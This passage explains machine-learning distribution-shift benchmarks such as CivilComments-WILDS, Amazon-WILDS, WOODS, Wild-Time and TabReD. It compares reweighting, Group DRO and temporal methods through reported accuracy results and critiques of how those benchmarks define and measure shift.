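Unlike the hospitals and cameras above, the groups that matter in CivilComments-WILDS, the standard dataset for subpopulation shift, all occur in training. Koh and colleagues built the dataset from about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. At least ten crowdworkers had rated each comment for toxicity, and crowdworkers had also marked which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These labels describe the people mentioned, not the commenter, and the model receives only the text.

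Comments about each of the eight identities are split into toxic and non-toxic groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. Grouping by identity alone would not be enough, because a model could be 80% accurate on comments about Christians and on comments about Muslims, yet miss toxic comments about Christians and flag harmless ones about Muslims.

### What upweighting changed

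In 2021, ERM reached 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% in the worst group. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0% but lowered average accuracy by about two points.

Suppose a rare group makes up 1% of the training data, and a change to the model would raise accuracy by 30 points in that group and lower it by one point everywhere else. Ordinary training weights every example equally, so the change would alter average accuracy by 0.01 × 30 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.69 points and isn't worth making. If the group is instead weighted to count for half the total, the same change raises the weighted average by 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 1 = 14.5 points. The rare examples already contained the information needed to improve accuracy in their group, and the new weights only give that information more influence.

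On CivilComments, however, most of the gain didn't depend on identity at all.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal weight for toxic and non-toxic | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal weight for four groups (toxicity × mention of Black people) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL on the same four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% |
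| IRM on the same four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO on the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight produced 13.2 of the 14 points. The remaining 0.8 could easily be chance, since that Group DRO model's worst-group score had a standard deviation of two points across runs.

CORAL and IRM scored about ten points higher than ERM because their implementation sampled the four groups equally before adding either method's penalty. Equal sampling alone reached 66.2%, and the best penalty strength found in the search was the lowest available value for both methods.

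Balancing the labels changes how the model classifies doubtful comments. If 30% of comments with a certain wording are toxic, a model trained without balancing classifies them all as harmless. When a tenth of all comments are toxic, balancing makes each toxic comment count nine times as much as a harmless one. This raises the weighted odds of toxicity for that wording from 3:7 to 27:7, so the model flags it. The model therefore catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones.

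ERM had done badly on toxic comments, with 57.4% accuracy on those mentioning other religions. Label-balanced Group DRO shifted errors towards harmless comments, and accuracy on those about some identities was also poor. The toxic shares below are calculated from the group sizes that Koh and colleagues give for the test data.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
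|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model flags harmless comments about it. This could be because the model associates the mention itself with toxicity, although harmless comments on these subjects may also be harder to judge. Adding mentions of Black people to the grouping slightly improved the model's performance on comments that mention them, but worsened it on some others, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

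*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) points out that label shift calls for weights by label, and subpopulation shift for weights by group. CivilComments is a case of subpopulation shift, so in theory label weights are unsuitable for it. They still do well there because every group is defined partly by its label.

The weights needn't be exactly equal either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simple classifier for 117,649 training mixtures of four groups. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 92.1% when each group supplied a quarter of the data, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. The calculation assumes normally distributed features, but in experiments with bird photographs, many unequal mixtures matched or beat the equal one.

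### How well the dataset fits the definition

Although subpopulation shift is supposed to mean that the proportions of the groups change, in CivilComments they are similar in the training, validation and test data. The shift comes from scoring models by their accuracy in the worst group, which is the same as their accuracy on a hypothetical test set made up of that group alone.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that, for a fixed model, the effect of changing the group proportions depends on how far they move, how much the groups differ in error, and whether the move is towards the harder groups. On the CivilComments test set the proportions barely move, so the average looks fine, and the gap of 36.2 points appears only when all the weight is on the worst group.

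The groups also overlap. A comment about Black women, for example, belongs to both the female and the Black groups. The sizes of the 16 groups add up to 71,854, but the test set has 133,782 comments, so at least 46% of them mention none of the eight identities and don't affect the worst-group score. A model can also be accurate on two overlapping groups but inaccurate on the comments that belong to both. Koh and colleagues note that models may do poorly on comments mentioning several identities, but the dataset has too few of them for a reliable estimate.

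Treating every combination of the eight identities and the label as its own domain restores a clean mixture. This gives 2⁹ = 512 non-overlapping domains, and each of the 16 groups is a mixture of them. Group DRO trained on all 512 performed about as well as the other versions. Many of the combinations must be extremely rare, though, and any that appeared only in the test data would formally be an unseen domain. Yang and colleagues list a CivilComments test set of 71,854 examples, exactly the sum of the group sizes, so they presumably counted each comment once for every identity it mentions and dropped comments that mention none.

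The training and test comments in CivilComments come from different articles. If the articles were the domains, this split would be a case of domain generalisation. Koh and colleagues assigned the articles at random, so the two sets should be about equally difficult, much as with the camera traps. But the benchmark has no held-out comments from the training articles, so it can't show whether new articles lower accuracy. CivilComments is a standard case of subpopulation shift because the benchmark defines its domains by identity rather than by article.

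### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues proposed a finer classification. They describe an input by its core features, which really do indicate the label, and by attributes such as the background of a photograph or the identity mentioned in a comment. Bayes' rule then splits the prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

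The factor for the core features is assumed to be the same in training and testing. The attribute factor and the label frequencies can differ, which gives four types of shift. Most real datasets show more than one.

They trained over 10,000 models to see where progress had been made, trying 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset and rerunning the best setting with three seeds. They also separated a network's features from its final classifier and balanced the training data for one part at a time. The last two columns show the resulting change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

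| Type | What is wrong with the training data | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label, but not in testing | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

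For spurious correlations and class imbalance, ordinary training seems to learn adequate features but combine them badly. Retraining only the last layer fixes much of the problem. For attribute imbalance, the features need to be improved. The poor results for that type are partly due to the experiment's design. The algorithms had no attribute labels, so methods designed for groups had to use the classes instead and could not directly give rare attribute values more weight.

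CivilComments counts as attribute imbalance and class imbalance in this scheme, which fits the large gain from balancing the labels. It doesn't count as a spurious correlation, although Koh and colleagues introduced it as a test of spurious correlations. The toxicity rate varies with the identity mentioned, from 9% to 32%, but far less than hair colour varies with gender in the celebrity photographs.

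The finer types of subpopulation shift also matter for predicting how well a model will do on unlabelled test data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when the groups combine categories with strongly correlated attributes, but work when each group is a single category of object. In the second case, the average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.64 to 0.79.

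Attribute generalisation is a different matter, because a group with no training data has a mixture weight of zero. Yang and colleagues include three datasets of this type, and none of them fits the WILDS definition of subpopulation shift:

- NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed from training every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 images, then tested on those combinations as well as the others. With combinations as domains, this is a hybrid with partial overlap.
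- ImageNetBG trains on photographs with their original backgrounds and tests on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images.
- Living17, a part of BREEDS, tests on unseen subclasses of animals and is plain domain generalisation.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses NICO++ as a subpopulation benchmark but also calls it a domain generalisation dataset. The results are more consistent with some groups having zero weight in training than with the subpopulation label. ERM reached 35.0% accuracy in the worst group, and weighting the classes equally reduced this to 25.0%. The best method reached 38.0%, but its gain over ERM was within the variation between runs.

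### When nobody has labelled the groups

Training data can include a group without labels showing which examples belong to it. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Many methods that don't need these labels still use group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training.

Group labels may be largely unnecessary for choosing when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared ways of making that choice with the best possible one. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best possible, on average over six datasets. Stopping at the highest accuracy in the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. On CivilComments the gaps were 13.7 and 3.2 points.

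Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called MARLA in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%. They give more weight to examples where the model gave the correct label a low probability, then find the few directions in the feature space along which these weighted examples vary most. Finally, they make a small correction to the model's output, restricted to those directions. Without any group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 63.2% to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 85.4% to 91.4%.

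The generative classifier that did well on tumour slides also needs no group labels. For text, Li and colleagues train a language model on comments that each begin with a marker for "toxic" or "non-toxic". To classify a new comment, they try both markers and choose the one that makes the text more probable. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. That drop may be too large for a moderation system, and simply balancing the classes had raised worst-group accuracy to 58.1% with hardly any loss in average accuracy.

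*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, 78.7%. Its method trains the features without group labels but fits the final classifier on validation data with labelled groups. That last step seems to account for much of the score. In one controlled comparison, two ways of training the features scored 69.0% and 78.9% in the worst group, and both scored between 90% and 91% after the classifier was refitted.

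| Work and method | Use of group labels | Worst group on CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, Group DRO | training | 70.0% |
| Li and colleagues, generative | none | 61.4% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, MARLA | none | 71.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, ProME | fitting and choosing the classifier | 78.7% |

These scores are only roughly comparable. ERM's score alone ranges from 48.0% to 63.2% in the works above, depending on the network, its pretraining and the stopping rule. Wang and colleagues also took the results for competing methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. Still, a method without group labels can now match the score Group DRO achieved with them in 2021.

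Generated data might also replace the labelled validation groups. *SAGE* (2026) reports 82.6% in the worst group on the celebrity photographs with generated validation images, against 62.8% with real ones. This comparison favours the generated images, because the version with real images was run without the repeated sampling that normally stabilises it. On the bird photographs, real images were slightly better, at 89.7% against 88.6%.

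Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, when only some of the groups have labels, there is always a group whose omission leaves Group DRO without a guarantee. Either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution is worse than ERM for the omitted group. This doesn't mean that every omitted group suffers, and the experiments are more encouraging. With only one identity labelled, Group DRO still scored between 62.9% and 66.7% over all the groups, while ERM scored 48.0% in the same experiment. Balancing toxic and harmless comments about one identity probably also helps with the others, since the general shortage of toxic comments caused most of the problem.

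### New reviewers and the tenth percentile

In Amazon-WILDS, a model uses the text of a review to predict how many stars, from one to five, the customer gave the product. Each reviewer is a domain. Koh and colleagues trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 others. By the formula, this is plain domain generalisation, since no test reviewer appears in the training data.

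They still classify it as a hybrid, because they want the model to work for nearly everyone. They compute accuracy separately for each reviewer and score the model by the 10th percentile, the accuracy that a tenth of reviewers fall below. ERM was 71.9% accurate on average and 53.8% at the 10th percentile. Its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

Some of this spread is luck. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, the 10th percentile would be 65.4% with 75 reviews per person. But luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points between reviewers, and the observed scores suggest about 14. Because variances add, the real variation has a standard deviation of roughly 13 points, so the low score mostly reflects real differences between reviewers.

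The benchmark also includes held-out reviews by people in the training set, so researchers can separate the effect of new people from the effect of the score.

| Reviewers | Average accuracy | 10th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 74.7% | 57.3% | 17.4 points |
| New | 71.9% | 53.8% | 18.1 points |

The model scores 2.8 points lower on average for new reviewers than for those it has already seen, and 3.5 points lower at the 10th percentile. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is about five times the 3.5-point drop, and is nearly the same for both groups. Some reviewers may write texts that give little indication of their rating. One customer in the dataset, for example, complained that the colour of a pair of shoes faded very quickly but gave them five stars.

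None of the special methods helped. At the 10th percentile for new reviewers, Group DRO scored 53.3%, CORAL 52.9% and IRM 52.4%. Balancing the star ratings, similar to the method that had worked well on CivilComments, gave 52.0%. Even for reviewers in the training set, Group DRO scored 55.8%, below ERM's 57.3%. If the reviewers with the highest loss are those whose ratings the text doesn't explain, giving them more weight can't teach the model much.

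### Does the setting belong to the data or the goal?

The definitions distinguish the settings by which domains occur in training and testing, but the hybrid label for Amazon depends on what the benchmark's designers want from the model. If they scored the model by its plain average performance on the same reviews, the dataset would presumably count as ordinary domain generalisation.

Py150-WILDS, a code-completion dataset, is a better example of a hybrid shift that arises from the score. The test code comes from repositories absent from training, and the score counts only class and method names, which programmers most often want completed. Training also includes punctuation, keywords and other kinds of word, so the test combines new repositories with a change in the proportions of known kinds of word. ERM was 67.9% accurate on new repositories and 75.4% on those in training.

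Amazon has no such second attribute. Its score gives some reviewers more weight than others, but all of them are new. A score can change the weights of the test domains, which is how it creates the whole shift on CivilComments, but it can't add a missing domain to the training data. It is clearer to call Amazon domain generalisation with a score for the tail, and to keep "hybrid" for cases in which the share of some known part of the data changes.

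A shop can use its existing reviewers' past ratings to predict their future ones better, and Koh and colleagues suggest models that adapt to each user. For example, the ratings of someone who gives five stars to anything that arrives on time soon become easy to predict. A new reviewer has no past ratings, so the shop has to wait for the first few before it can adapt its predictions to that person.

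## Electricity demand and dated records: time as a known or an unseen domain

"Temporal shift" has no fixed place among the three settings, because whether a date belongs to a known or an unseen domain depends on how time is divided. Hospitals, cameras and reviewers are easier to classify, since their names can be looked up in the training data. Suppose a model is trained on data that ends in 2025 and tested on a day in July 2026. If the domains are years, this is domain generalisation, because 2026 is not in the training data. If the domains are calendar months, it is subpopulation shift, as long as the training data includes earlier Julys.

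### Differences between people and differences between hours

In *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of dividing such data into domains. Their example is a smartwatch that monitors its owner's health. Wrists differ in size and hair, so each person is a "source-domain" that contains all of that person's recordings. Heart rate is usually lower at night, so times of day are "time-domains", and a single recording passes through several. A model that relies on the time of day could raise a false alarm when the owner works a night shift.

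Two synthetic datasets, TCMNIST-Source and TCMNIST-Time, allow a direct comparison. Each example is a video of four handwritten digits, coloured red or green. From the second frame on, the model must predict whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digits predict the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of cases, depending on the domain.

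In TCMNIST-Source, the rate of agreement is constant within a video and differs between videos. In TCMNIST-Time, the rate is 90% on the second frame of every video, 80% on the third and 10% on the fourth. In both, the model trains on the 90% and 80% domains and is tested on the 10% domain.

ERM reached 10.1% accuracy on the first version and 9.9% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. Colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the training cases and the digits in only 75%, so a model that minimises its average training loss learns to use colour. The eight other methods in the benchmark also scored about 10%. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the test domain, which nobody could do in practice, IRM rose to 52.7% and 50.6%, roughly the level of guessing. An unseen period can evidently lower accuracy as much as an unseen source.

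The two versions give different results in the control experiment, in which the model trains on all three domains. On the 10% domain, it scored 68.4% in TCMNIST-Source and about 90% in TCMNIST-Time. The likely reason is that a frame's position in the video identifies its domain in TCMNIST-Time. A model that can tell the fourth frame from the others can reverse the colour rule there and be right 90% of the time. The model's scores on the three frames were about 91%, 81% and 90%, almost exactly what the best use of colour would give. In TCMNIST-Source, nothing in the video identifies its domain. Colour predicts the label correctly in only 60% of cases across the three domains, so the digits are more reliable.

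A model can learn a separate rule for a period that occurred in training if the input shows which period it is. The gap also depends on the control score, so it is 58 points for the first version and 79 for the second, even though ERM failed equally badly on both.

The seven real datasets in WOODS differ both in what defines a domain and in whether the test domains are new.

| Dataset and task | Domains | Test domains | Without the shift | With the shift |
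|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, sleep stages | five recording machines | new | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| SEDFx, sleep stages | four age groups | new | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| PCL, imagined movements | three research groups' data | new | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| HHAR, physical activities | five phones and watches | new | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| LSA64, sign language | five pairs of signers | new | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| AusElec, electricity demand | twelve months and holidays | known | error of 232 | error of 397 |
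| IEMOCAP, emotions in conversation | 11 kinds of emotional change | known | 69.1% | 57.7% |

All the source-domain datasets test on new domains and both time-domain datasets test on known ones, but the benchmark could have been built differently, since a time-domain can also be new, as it is in TCMNIST-Time.

Even source domains don't always isolate one cause. Accuracy on the sleep recordings from machine C was 63.4% when training included that machine and 40.1% when it didn't. The five people recorded on it had an average age of 73, compared with averages of 26 to 37 for the other machines. Leaving machine C out of training therefore tests the model on a much older group of sleepers as well as a new machine.

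### Months and holidays

AusElec contains 13 years of half-hourly electricity demand from five Australian states. The model forecasts the next day's demand from the past seven days of demand, 42 earlier values and five calendar features, such as the hour and the day of the year. Twelve of the 13 domains are the calendar months, and the thirteenth is a set of seven public holidays, including Good Friday, Anzac Day and Christmas Day.

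Forecasts are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual demand, so lower is better. One model, trained on all 13 domains, had an average RMSE of 232 across the domains and 397 in the worst one. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues treat the average as in-distribution performance and the worst-domain result as out-of-distribution performance. As with the online comments, the shift comes entirely from moving all the weight to one known group.

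Holidays are the reason for including the dataset. They make up about 2% of the days in a year, and Gagnon-Audet and colleagues note that forecasting models often fail to capture them. The calendar features help only partly, because the day of the year identifies Christmas but not Easter, whose date changes from year to year.

Giving rare domains more weight helped a lot on the comments but made no clear difference here. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained ERM on the data as they come and again with the 13 domains balanced, which raises the holidays' share from about 2% to 8%. They also chose the final model in two ways.

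| How the final model was chosen | Worst-domain RMSE, data as they come | Worst-domain RMSE, domains balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 410 | 397 |
| Lowest error in the worst domain | 396 | 404 |

Balancing helped under one rule and hurt slightly under the other, and the differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Group DRO did somewhat worse than balanced ERM, at 409 and 424.

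The error may be higher in the worst domain because that domain is harder to forecast. RMSE is also measured in units of demand, so the same percentage error produces a larger RMSE in months when people use more electricity. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues acknowledge that the average level of error may be unattainable in some domains, and they leave the obvious check, training and testing on one domain alone, to future work. Until someone does this, we can't treat the difference of 165 as the amount by which a better method could reduce the error.

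A time-domain can be a type of change rather than a calendar period. In IEMOCAP, actors perform emotional dialogues, and the model must recognise the emotion in each utterance. Its domains are kinds of emotional change from the same speaker's previous utterance, such as from happy to neutral, with one domain for no change and one for all the rare changes. The rare-change domain has only 22 training utterances, compared with 3,785 in the no-change domain. Here too, balanced training did no better than ordinary training in the worst domain (57.7% against 58.2%). A demand forecaster always knows whether tomorrow is a holiday, but the model cannot be told which emotional change has occurred, because that would give away the answer.

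### Later years as new domains

The AusElec readings could also have been used to test domain generalisation. If each of the 13 years were a domain and the last were held out, the model would face a new domain, even though the readings and the task were the same.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) follow this second approach in *Wild-Time*. They use the mixture formula from WILDS with timestamps in place of domains, and train on the past to predict the future. Two neighbouring timestamps, unlike two domains, may have the same distribution.

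The benchmark has five datasets and six tasks. Its main test, Eval-Fix, splits the data at one date and reports the model's average performance across the later periods and its performance in the worst one. A second test, Eval-Stream, is closer to how companies maintain their models. It updates the model at each timestamp and scores it on the next several, for example the next ten years of school portraits.

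The table gives the ERM results under Eval-Fix. The last column is a control in which Yao and colleagues merged training data from all periods and scored the model on the later periods.

| Task | Training period | Test period | Score on training period | Score on later period | Later period, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
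| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| Topic of news headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Field of research preprints | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%. This looks too high, since the scores in the table fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. The drops are also larger than a typical choice of dates would produce, because they included only datasets with a substantial drop and, for each one, tried a range of split dates and kept the one with the largest gap.

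On five of the six tasks, mixed training recovered most or all of the loss, so the later data were not much harder in themselves. The model mainly lacked recent examples. But the merged training sets were presumably larger than the original ones, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

The exception is readmission, where mixed training scored about four points lower than training on the past alone. This control therefore gives no evidence that missing recent data caused the 11.7-point drop, though Yao and colleagues write that it showed large gaps on every task. The later admissions may be harder to predict, or three runs may be too few to tell, since the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 points.

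### Thirteen methods and no consistent winner

Yao and colleagues compared ERM with 12 other methods from four families: continual learning, invariant learning, self-supervised learning and weight averaging. None consistently beat ERM.

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO need domain labels, which a stream of dated records doesn't have. Yao and colleagues created them by sliding a window along the timeline and treating the records in each window as a domain. For example, a three-year window over seven years of data gives five overlapping domains, from years 1 to 3 through to years 5 to 7. The windowed versions usually did a little better than the original methods, but Group DRO still reached only 39.1% on the preprints, against 45.9% for ERM.

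Continual-learning methods train on one period after another, so the most recent data influence the final model most. On the preprints, the four methods scored between 50.2% and 50.4%, more than four points above ERM. On deaths in hospital, they scored 62% to 63%, about ten points below ERM. Yao and colleagues point out that most such methods aim to prevent a model from forgetting old tasks, whereas the benchmark tests it on future data.

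The best method on the portraits, at 84.3%, was stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the course of training and does not use dates.

Models sometimes did better on test data further from the training period. Accuracy on the portraits was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986, although the training data ended in 1970. For ERM, accuracy in the worst year was 63.1%, more than 16 points below the average. Hairstyles and clothes can move away from those of the training period and partly return, so elapsed time is only a rough guide to how much the data have changed.

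### What changes with the date

Several parts of the distribution can change at once. Every Wild-Time task has some label shift, because label frequencies vary over the years. The inputs also change. Students in later yearbooks have different smiles, hairstyles and glasses, and later news headlines mention products and events that didn't exist during the training period.

The correct label for the same input can also change. According to Yao and colleagues, the phrase "neural network attack" was at first popular in computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning. A paper with the phrase in its title would once most probably have been about security, but would now more probably be about machine learning. This is concept shift, and weighting the old examples more heavily can't correct it, because they associate the phrase with security. If only the proportions of the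 categories had changed, reweighting the examples could in principle have been enough.

A fixed model can become much less accurate over time. Yao and colleagues describe a system that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It performed remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it predicted twice the actual number of cases.

### Records from one hospital

The two clinical tasks in Wild-Time use MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The benchmark's version has 270,617 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The model uses the codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments to predict, in one task, whether the patient died in hospital and, in the other, whether the patient returned within 15 days.

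All the records come from a single medical centre, so the test domain is known by source but new by date. A model can fail on later patients even in the hospital that supplied its training data, because new treatments appear and the mix of patients changes. The AUROC for predicting deaths fell from 90.9% to 72.9% on later patients, and mixed training brought it back to 91.0%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the 72.9% score had a standard deviation of nine points across three runs.

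To protect patients' privacy, the database gives the year of admission only within a three-year range. The 12 years therefore form four periods, two for training and two for testing. With only two training periods, a method can detect a change between them but can't tell a steady trend from a single jump.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used the same database to study how well clinical models hold up as the data change over time. Yao and colleagues report that the tasks included predicting deaths, length of stay, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation, and that methods for domain generalisation and for adaptation to unlabelled data produced less robust models than ERM.

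### Seasons, years and trends

AusElec and Wild-Time suggest treating a recurring season as a known domain and a future year as an unseen one. This works for seasons only if the training data cover at least one full cycle. For a model trained only on data from January to June, the first October is an unseen domain.

Kolesnikov uses "temporal shift" to mean subpopulation shift. This usage fits the seasonal case, but not the case of a clinical model that has to work on next year's patients.

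Most real series contain both kinds of change. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) describe a common way of splitting a series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder. They also model the training distribution as a weighted mixture of hidden domains and treat examples within a domain as interchangeable. If "July" is a domain, a July day from the first year of AusElec should be interchangeable with one from the thirteenth. But if demand has grown in between, the two days are not interchangeable, and the domain lacks the fixed distribution that the mixture model assumes.

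A trend also has an order, but the definitions of the settings ignore it because the mixture formula is a sum, whose terms can be in any order. Training on 2008 to 2013 and testing on 2014 therefore has the same formal description as training on every year except 2010 and testing on 2010, although the second task is usually easier because the training data include years before and after 2010.

Suppose average July demand was 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 units in five successive years, and the task is to forecast the sixth. The table shows the error of three possible forecasts.

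| Forecast for year 6 | Error if growth continues (110) | Error if growth stops (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years: 104 | 6 | 4 |
| Same as last year: 108 | 2 | 0 |
| Continued trend: 110 | 0 | 2 |

No mixture of the five years has an average above 108, so worst-case training does not cover the 110 that the trend predicts. Reaching 110 takes a weight of 2 on year 5 and −1 on year 4, since 2 × 108 − 106 = 110. *Risk Extrapolation* also allows negative weights, but its domains have no order, so it has to guard against shifts in many directions, whereas dates single out one. The last column shows that if the trend has ended, continuing it gives a worse forecast than repeating last year's figure.

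### Methods that use the order

Research on temporal domain generalisation uses this order. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, define it as a special case of domain generalisation in which the domains lie on a single ordered scale, every training domain comes before every test domain, and the model receives the position of the test domain. The number of a new year at least places it after the others at a known distance, whereas the name of a new hospital gives no information about how its slides will look.

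Helli and colleagues train a network on millions of artificial datasets in which the causal relations between variables drift over time. The network takes an entire new dataset, with its dates, as input and predicts the later cases without further training. On 18 small tabular datasets, eight of them synthetic, it reached 74.4% accuracy on later data, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competing methods.

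Earlier methods in this area tried to forecast all the weights of a future network, which becomes far too expensive for large models. Others forecast only the last layer and left the rest unchanged. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, adjust the whole network without forecasting each weight. Their method, TEA, works as follows:

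1. Train a base model on all the training periods together, ignoring the dates.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest back to the earliest, with a penalty on changes to important weights. This gives one "expert" model for each period.
3. Subtract the base model's weights from each expert's, and find the few directions in which the experts differ most. Each expert then becomes a point in a space of few dimensions, and the points in date order form a path.
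4. Extend the path to the future date with ARIMA, a standard forecasting method for time series.
5. Average the experts' weights into a single network, giving more influence to experts closer to the forecast point.

If d_i is the distance of expert i from the forecast and d_max is the largest such distance, the expert's share is

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

With three experts at distances 1, 2 and 4 and r = 1, the shares are 3/5, 2/5 and 0. With r = 2 they are 9/13, 4/13 and 0, so a higher r gives the nearest expert a larger share.

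The design balances two sources of error. Averaging many models evenly reduces random error, while favouring those that suit the future reduces systematic error. The second step needs the penalty because averaging two networks' weights works well only if the weights are similar.

The shares are never negative, so TEA uses the trend only to give some past experts larger shares than others. In the electricity example, it would be closer to repeating last year's figure than to continuing the growth. This limits both its possible gain from a steady trend and its possible loss when the trend ends.

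Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven datasets. Four came from Wild-Time, but most of those had different split dates, so the scores can't be compared with those above. Mean accuracy on future periods across the seven datasets was 75.8% for TEA, 72.7% for ERM and 74.1% for DiWA, a method that averages networks without using dates. TEA took about a third more computing time than ERM on average.

The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 69% over earlier temporal methods. That figure comes from a collection of dated photographs, on which TEA scored 67.0% and one earlier method scored 39.4%. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 63.2%, so TEA's gain over it was 3.8 points.

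Liu and colleagues also tested how much the order matters. When they reversed the shares, so that the experts furthest from the forecast had the most influence, average accuracy fell to 70.1%, below ERM's. In a second test, they shuffled the training periods.

| Method | School portraits | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 59.8% |
| DiWA | 95.4% | 60.8% |
| TEA, periods shuffled | 95.5% | 60.9% |
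| TEA, periods in order | 96.0% | 62.5% |

On the portraits, TEA gained 7.5 points over ERM and kept 7.0 of them without the correct order, so almost all of the improvement came from averaging networks. On the satellite images, TEA gained only 2.7 points, of which the correct order contributed 1.6.

TEA assumes that the data change smoothly, and Liu and colleagues say it can't guarantee good performance after an abrupt change. Yao and colleagues deliberately excluded such changes from Wild-Time. They left out a dataset on how strongly candidate drugs bind to proteins because performance collapsed suddenly in 2017, the first test year. The correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.36 with training on the past and 0.72 with mixed training. That gap is larger than most in the benchmark, so Wild-Time is more representative of changes that dates help with than of change over time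 in general. Helli and colleagues give the clinical example of models that predicted deaths in intensive care but failed to adapt to patients with COVID-19. Trends in the earlier records could not have shown what those patients would be like.

### Random splits hide the passage of time

Researchers often choose between known and unseen periods by accident, when they split a dataset at random. If a table covers five years, a random split puts all five in both the training and test data, in nearly the same proportions, so there is almost no shift to measure. Splitting the same table by date makes the last year an unseen domain.

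Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025), in *TabReD*, examined 100 datasets used to compare methods for tabular data. After setting aside those with other problems, they found 53 that may have drifted during collection, though studies generally split them at random. Eleven of the 100, including well-known datasets on electricity and bicycle hire, leaked information from test to training data through faulty preparation, near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits.

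Rubachev and colleagues then assembled eight industry datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times, and split each one by date. The ranking of the methods and the performance gaps between them differed significantly from those under random splits. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, lost much of its lead. Overall, the best performers were tree-based methods like XGBoost and simple neural networks with a special encoding of numerical inputs. Many newer, more complex designs that had looked better on academic datasets showed no advantage.

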